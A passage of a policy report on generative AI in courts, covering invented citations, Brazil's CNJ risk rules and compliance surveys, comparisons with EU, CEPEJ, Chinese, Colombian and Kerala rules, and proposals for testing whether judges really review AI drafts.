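Judges and clerks also make mistakes without AI. *Lo que abunda*, a commentary on an Argentine ruling, describes how appeal judges in Junín warned a justice of the peace about misusing copy and paste. Text copied from an old judgment can leave a party's arguments unanswered as completely as a chatbot's draft can. However, invented precedents seem to be new. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, told the ABA Journal that she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case.

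Courts also catch some AI errors before they reach a judgment. In a South African case from January 2025, a judge found that only two of the nine cases cited in an application existed. The judge then asked ChatGPT about one of the doubtful citations, and it wrongly confirmed that the case was real and relevant. Models have improved since, but this experiment is a good reason to check citations in a legal database instead of asking another chatbot.

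Neals responded to the New Jersey error with a written ban on generative AI for research and drafting. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors said courts had more to gain by embracing the technology. Mawson's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (2026) describes a South African judgment from August 2026 that supports their view. A bank wanted to repossess a car from its owner, Masina, who said the bank had ignored some of his payments. The judge had ChatGPT match Masina's payment records with the bank's ledger, then checked the result and found that the bank had counted the payments. Masina lost the car, but the judgment disclosed the use of ChatGPT and set out the reconciliation, so he could compare it with his own records and challenge any omissions.

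## What oversight has been required, and can it work at speed?

Almost every rule on AI in courts relies on a judge to review the output and take responsibility for the decision. None of the main rules appears to limit the judge's caseload or set aside time for the review. Brazil also requires risk ratings, records and audits, but many of its courts didn't have them in place by the end of 2025. Several proposals would test whether the judge's review works, but courts have hardly tried them.

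### What Brazil bans and restricts

The CNJ's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) sorts court AI by risk and bans some uses. It bars courts from using tools whose results people can't review or change, and from justifying a decision by predicting from someone's traits or behaviour that they will commit a crime. Brazilian judges therefore probably couldn't rely on risk scores like those in Wisconsin and Virginia. The resolution also bans software that ranks people to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible, and software that recognizes emotions from biometric data.

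High-risk tools include those that evaluate disputed evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. A court that uses one must log its operations, record how much human supervision went into its results, arrange regular audits and publish an assessment of its effects on people's rights. Low-risk tools include those that transcribe hearings, group cases or summarize documents under supervision. The court only has to register and periodically review these.

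Drafting tools could count as either high-risk or low-risk. A draft that rejects a passenger's claim because a storm closed the airport applies the law to particular facts, which sounds high-risk. But the resolution's annex classifies drafting text for a judge's decision as low-risk, even on the main issues of the case, if the judge supervises and finalizes the text. This reasoning is circular, because the tool is rated low-risk on the condition that a judge reviews its work, but that rating exempts the court from arranging the regular audits that might show whether the judge did.

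Courts seem to have chosen the lower rating for most of these tools. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 157 AI projects, of which 56 generate text such as drafts, orders or judgments. Courts rated only six of the 157 as high-risk, so at least 50 of the 56 don't have that rating, though some may not have been rated yet.

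The low rating for summaries is also open to question. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers, reported to the General Assembly in July 2025 that it is extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist judges from those that interfere in decisions. For instance, a summary that plays down part of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard that evidence (Satterthwaite, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*).

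The resolution makes the right to challenge AI output one of its principles, but litigants may find that right hard to use. A judge can choose whether to mention AI in a decision, although the court's internal system must record its use automatically. A litigant who doesn't know that software wrote the draft has little reason to challenge it. The bar association is in a better position, because it can see audit reports and ask the national AI committee to consider an audit when there are signs that a tool has violated someone's rights. Representatives of the bar, public defenders and civil society sit on the committee but can't vote.

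### How many Brazilian courts comply

In November 2025, courts answered two CNJ surveys about AI. One covered individual projects. The other, published as the CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), covered how 51 courts manage AI in general.

| What the resolution requires | What courts reported |
|---|---|
| Rate each tool's risk | 115 of 157 projects rated |
| Register tools in the national catalogue, Sinapses | 51 of 157 projects registered |
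| Assess the impact of high-risk tools | 6 high-risk projects, 2 projects with an impact assessment |
| Automatically log the use of generative AI in decisions | 16 of the 33 courts to which this applied |
| Publish results | 13 of 157 projects with public performance reports |

Courts considered 56 of the projects fully compliant, were still adapting 40, and had not assessed the other 61. The resolution gave courts until March 2026 to adapt existing projects, which makes these figures less worrying. However, 92 of the projects were already in regular use, so courts were using many of them on people's cases before anyone had finished checking them against the rules.

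The surveys may also make oversight look better than it was, because information technology staff filled in 78% of the forms about courts. They should know whether a system keeps a log, but they cannot know whether a judge read a draft before signing it. About 45% of the courts had no formal guidance on personal use of generative AI by judges and staff, and nearly a quarter said they relied on personal accounts, half of them free ones.

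The projects' goals help explain why courts know so little about quality. Courts could list up to three goals for each project, and they said 105 projects were meant to speed up cases and 51 to improve decisions. Only 32 projects had performance indicators that the court monitored regularly, and the CNJ doesn't report what those indicators measured.

The CNJ's *Ata N. 2429823* (2025), the minutes of the committee's December 2025 meeting, shows that members knew about these problems. They planned to rebuild Sinapses so that courts could update their entries continuously instead of through annual surveys. This would give the committee a better inventory of tools, but it wouldn't show how judges use them.

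The committee can set a deadline for fixing a problem and report a court to the competent authority, but it has no disciplinary role. Courts must tell it within 72 hours about incidents that harm their systems, data or services. That rule works well for a data leak, which triggers an alarm. If a draft leaves out a tenant's defence, the 72 hours begin only when somebody notices, because no alarm alerts the court.

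The CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166* (2026), which contains the committee's internal rules, calls for audits of every AI system before use and periodically afterwards, "whenever possible". Raising a tool's risk rating, for example to move a drafting tool into the high-risk group, takes a majority of all voting members, while lowering it takes only a majority of those present.

### How other countries' rules differ

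The European Union's AI Act is stricter about drafting tools. It classifies AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Purely administrative tools are excluded, and a developer can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that a tool does only a narrow or preparatory task. Courts and developers will probably argue about whether summarizing counts as a preparatory task.

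Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, a court that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A judge might argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act doesn't mention time or caseload. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

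The non-binding *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on court efficiency (CEPEJ), state that judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions and should never have to justify departing from one. The warning systems in some Chinese courts, which require judges to explain unusual sentences to court leaders, would conflict with this guidance. But CEPEJ also wants procedural law to determine when AI is used, so that judges don't have to switch it on. A judge who wants to opt out would then have to act against the default.

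CEPEJ recommends introducing generative AI in phases, starting with administrative work. Proposed drafts that apply case law come last, and only in highly standardized procedures. It advises courts to try the tools first in cases such as payment orders and small claims where all the evidence is in documents, and to be ready to withdraw them. This approach is sensible, but a court could do well on every measure CEPEJ suggests for the first two phases (workload, user satisfaction, adaptation time, efficiency, bias and patterns of use) while its judgments answered fewer of the parties' arguments.

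China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that allows AI to assist judges but never to decide for them, however advanced it becomes. Judges remain responsible for their decisions, and users may stop using the software at any time. The opinion also encourages courts to develop warnings for rulings that deviate from the norm, so a judge who ignores the software may still have to explain the decision to a superior.

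In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child had to pay fees for therapy and had included its answers in the judgment. The Court found no violation of due process because the judge had decided the case and given reasons before turning to the chatbot. It also said judges should be open about such use and verify the answers, and told the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, which followed in December 2024. Requiring the judge to decide first is a good principle, but the Court had to infer the order of events largely from the finished judgment, and a judge could just as easily ask the chatbot first and write the reasons afterwards.

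The High Court of Kerala went further in a July 2025 policy for the Indian state's district courts. Judges may not use AI to reach findings or decide on orders or judgments. They may use only approved tools and must keep a record of each use, including how a person checked the result. A breach can lead to disciplinary action, which gives the policy more force than Brazil's resolution. But judges risk punishment if they admit to a poor check, so they may record more careful checks than they carried out.

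In a March 2025 judgment, Pakistan's Supreme Court held that courts' legitimacy depends on the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience" (quoted by Satterthwaite), and it recommended guidelines for the judiciary. This account, based on the litigant's experience, describes an individualized hearing better than most AI rules do, but it does not explain how anyone would check that the judge had listened.

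UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published guidelines on the use of AI in courts in December 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, they set out 15 principles, emphasize human oversight and auditability, and are meant as a benchmark for national rules. In a 2023 survey cited in UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), 44% of judges and other court professionals used AI for work, but only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines or offered training.

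### Can a judge who reviews and signs provide real oversight?

Satterthwaite calls verification a "myth" when courts treat it as a general remedy. Some systems don't let a judge see whether flawed data influenced the result. Even where checking is possible, a proper check may mean repeating the tool's work, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. Courts should therefore decide whether checking is feasible before they give a task to an AI tool.

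This objection is strongest for summaries, because a judge has to read the original to find out what a summary left out. Checking transcripts or calculations usually takes much less time than producing them, so a court can require these checks and still save time.

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, makes a broader case against rules that rely on human reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from its output, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". All assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests people often can't.

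Green also objects that these policies can make matters worse. A promise of human review makes officials and the public feel safe, so a faulty tool becomes easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that sold it. Kerala's policy carries this risk because it allows the court to punish a judge for failing to check properly, but not the administrator whose target left no time to do so.

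Lack of time is part of the problem Green describes. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (reported by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). In the earlier example of a judge's day, a target of 12 cases left too little time to check every draft. The average Brazilian judge closed 2,389 cases in 2024. Spending 10 minutes checking each one would take 398 hours, or about 50 eight-hour days. Brazil's resolution requires "effective" supervision but doesn't specify how judges should find the time for it.

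The evidence from courts supports only part of Green's argument. US judges often overruled risk scores, so people can reject an algorithm's advice, but in the mid-Atlantic bail study most of them did so in the wrong cases. The law students who reviewed debt claims did much better. They had training, a short list of specific questions, links to the evidence and enough time. The quality of human review seems to depend heavily on these conditions, which most rules leave to each court.

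Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt one, and to show evidence that their planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. A court might, for example, have to show that judges with a drafting tool and a target of 10 cases a day still notice missing arguments.

Public approval is harder to apply to courts than to most agencies. If a parliament or ministry could veto judges' tools, it might use that power to influence their decisions. Satterthwaite recommends that judges decide which tools to adopt, after consulting technologists, lawyers and the public. But judges who want lighter caseloads may assess a tool too generously if it reduces their work. One compromise would be to let judges decide but have outside researchers test the tools and publish the results.

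Rules on court AI lack caseload limits even where the body that writes them could set such limits. Brazil's CNJ writes the country's rules on court AI and helps set the national target of deciding more cases than litigants file. It could exempt a court from higher targets while judges learn to use a new drafting tool, or require the court to measure how long a proper check takes before any target changes. Either rule would make some litigants wait longer than if judges were only asked to be careful.

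### Recording a decision before the draft appears

Courts can protect a judge's own judgment by withholding the AI draft until the judge has recorded a provisional decision. Wu and Lin proposed that Chinese judges form a view before using sentencing tools, and Meng and Liu's guide would have software enforce a similar order. Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on the same idea. No court appears to have published a comparison of judges who work this way with judges who see the draft first.

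Having judges record a provisional view before they see the AI draft is most useful against automation bias. Suppose a judge records that a borrower should win because the bank charged the wrong interest rate, and the draft then rules for the bank. The conflict gives the judge a reason to go back to the contract. If the judge had seen the draft first, they might never have looked at the rate. The judge has to read the parties' papers before forming the provisional view, because a view based on an AI summary won't help catch an argument the summary left out.

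Recording a view in writing could also make a hasty judge less willing to abandon it. Liu and Li already worry that a draft written to support a judge's first impression will reinforce it. Courts could test the effect of recording a view by randomly choosing the cases in which judges must do so, then having reviewers who don't know which cases were chosen compare the judgments with the files.

Two minutes per case would add up to 80 hours a year, or ten working days, for the average Brazilian judge. The records would also need protection. If lawyers could demand them, they would treat a judge's carefully considered change of mind as a weakness to exploit on appeal, and judges would start to record as little as possible. Chubut's highest court holds that the way a judge reaches a decision is secret, so it would presumably object to releasing the records.

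### Keeping drafts and edits

A Brazilian resolution requires courts to log when generative AI helped to write a decision. The log shows that a judge used the tool, but not whether the judge changed its draft. For high-risk tools, the resolution also requires a record of the degree of human supervision. Extending that requirement to drafting tools would give auditors the first draft, the signed text and the time between them.

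Some courts could already use their records to check how carefully judges review AI drafts. In the CNJ's survey, 41% of respondents said they had complete, auditable logs of AI operations, and the Supreme Federal Court stores the text MARIA generates. No published audit appears to have used such records this way.

Stored drafts would be most useful for finding judgments that a judge signed almost unread. If a 20-page draft was open for 40 seconds and the judge changed nothing, someone should ask why. Longer times are harder to interpret, since the judge may have read a printed copy or left the draft open while away. The judge may also have changed nothing because the draft was good. If auditors count edits, judges can satisfy them by rearranging a few sentences.

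Storage costs little, but the records could threaten judges' independence. A court president who can see every draft could find out which judges resist the standard ruling and pass them over for promotion. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's warning that judges may face reprisals for deviating from AI recommendations, and that court administration software can be used to impose efficiency targets. An audit body separate from the people who decide promotions could hold the records, publish only court-wide figures, and release an individual judge's logs only in a formal misconduct case.

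### Reading a sample of closed cases

Reviewers could also read a random sample of closed files and compare each judgment with what the parties argued. This is the most direct way to find unanswered arguments and missed exceptions, including those that no party noticed. Brazil's resolution already calls for periodic reports on how AI tools affect fair judgment, and a sample would provide data for them.

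Researchers have shown that court records can be reviewed. Worledge and colleagues audited default judgments in Los Angeles, and Engel and Weinshall had law students code the files of Israeli small claims. But both were research projects, and neither compared judgments from before and after a court adopted a drafting tool.

A large court could easily afford such a comparison. Suppose 5% of judgments ignored a main argument before the tool arrived, and the court wants an 80% chance of noticing if that share doubles. It would need about 430 cases from each period. At an hour per file, one person could review all 860 in about half a working year. The sample would be too small to show much about individual judges or rare kinds of case.

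The reviewers should check whether a judgment addressed the main arguments and got the facts in the file right, not whether they would have decided differently, so that judges stay independent. Retired judges could do this, with two of them reading some of the same files to see how often they agree. The court would need to decide in advance what to do when reviewers find a serious mistake after the time for appeal has passed. Keeping quiet would be unfair to the affected party, but reopening the case would upset people who had relied on the result.

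### Planting errors in test files

A sample shows how many mistakes judges missed, but not how many they caught. Measuring that would require adding a known number of mistakes to the drafts judges review. Airport security scanners similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags to test whether staff notice them. Courts don't appear to have tried this with AI drafts.

Courts could safely test whether judges catch errors by planting them in drafts based on copies of closed cases. A judge would receive an old file and a draft that left out a main defence or changed a witness's statement. Nobody would be harmed if the judge missed the error. Planting errors in live cases would be unacceptable, because someone could lose their home or freedom if a judge missed one.

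One test file a month, at 45 minutes each, would take nine hours of a judge's time per year. Fifty judges would produce 600 results a year, enough to distinguish a court whose judges catch 80% of missing arguments from one whose judges catch 65%. The court could also give the same files to judges with different daily targets to measure how much speed weakens the check. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to producing the evidence that Green wants from courts before they rely on human review.

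Judges who recognize a test will be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate their usual care somewhat. The tests should look like ordinary work, so judges have to agree beforehand to receive them without warning. Many might fear that the results would become another ranking. Using volunteers and keeping the results anonymous would reduce that fear, though the judges most in need of testing may be the least likely to volunteer.

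### What the parties could catch

The parties know their own arguments better than any auditor, and they check at their own expense. In most known cases of unchecked AI text, a party or its lawyer noticed the problem. Telling parties about AI use would give more of them a reason to check.

Courts disagree about whether judges should disclose their use of AI. Colombia's Constitutional Court expects them to, while Brazil leaves the choice to the judge. Under guidance for England and Wales, judges generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. From December 2027, courts in the EU will have to inform people when a high-risk AI system helps to make a decision about them. According to the CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025), Brazil's AI committee has discussed having courts list their AI systems and the purpose of each on their websites. Such lists would be useful to researchers,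 but litigants couldn't use them to find out whether a tool had played a part in their own case.

A general notice that software was used would soon lose its value if it appeared on every judgment. A notice that software had summarized the defendant's reply, for example, would be more helpful because the defendant would know what to check. A court could also send the parties the summary before the judge decides. CEPEJ recommends that all parties have equal access to AI outputs, which would allow this. If the summary left out the landlord's late notice, a tenant could point this out in time for the judge to consider it.

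Showing parties the software's output and letting them reply would add a round of letters and perhaps a week to each case, and people without lawyers might not know what was missing. Some parties would also use their replies to reargue the whole case. A court could limit replies to one page and to corrections of omissions or mistakes. Judges might still resist disclosure if they expect losing parties to blame the software in every appeal, even when the decision is sound.

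A right to human reconsideration would help people who learn too late that a machine sorted or decided their case. Satterthwaite argues that the right to an independent tribunal includes access to a human judge, and that even people with small claims shouldn't have to give up that access. Brazil has a limited version of this right for grouped cases, which lets a party ask a judge to recognize that its case raises a different question.

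The right to have a human reconsider a decision is weaker when a judge has already signed it, because the court can reply that a human has considered the case, even if that person spent only a minute on it. To be useful, reconsideration would have to go to a different judge, who would read the party's papers before seeing the first decision or the AI draft. If 5% of the average Brazilian judge's cases were reconsidered and each took 45 minutes, this would take another judge about 90 hours a year. It would also help only those who asked for it, so people with lawyers would benefit most.

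### Targets for more than closures

All these checks compete with the target for closing cases, so some reform has to change the target itself. A court could count how many of the parties' main arguments each judgment answers and reward that along with closures. This proposal seems to follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only what is easy to count. No court appears to have tried it. The closest precedent is the US immigration courts' quota, which came with a limit on how many decisions higher bodies sent back.

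The number of arguments answered would be a poor target for individual judges, because a drafting tool can answer arguments that the judge never considered. Somebody would also have to decide which arguments were important enough to count. If court leaders did so, they would be grading judges' legal reasoning, which threatens independence more than counting closed files does. It would be safer for someone outside the court to measure answered arguments in a sample of cases and publish only the result for the whole court.

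The court could then tie its closure target to that result. It might raise the target from 8 cases a day to 10 only if the sample showed no increase in unanswered arguments, and lower it again if an increase appeared later. No judge would gain personally from padding a judgment, and administrators would have a reason to care about checking. If the target stayed at 8, people with pending cases would wait longer, so the court would also need to ask for more judges.
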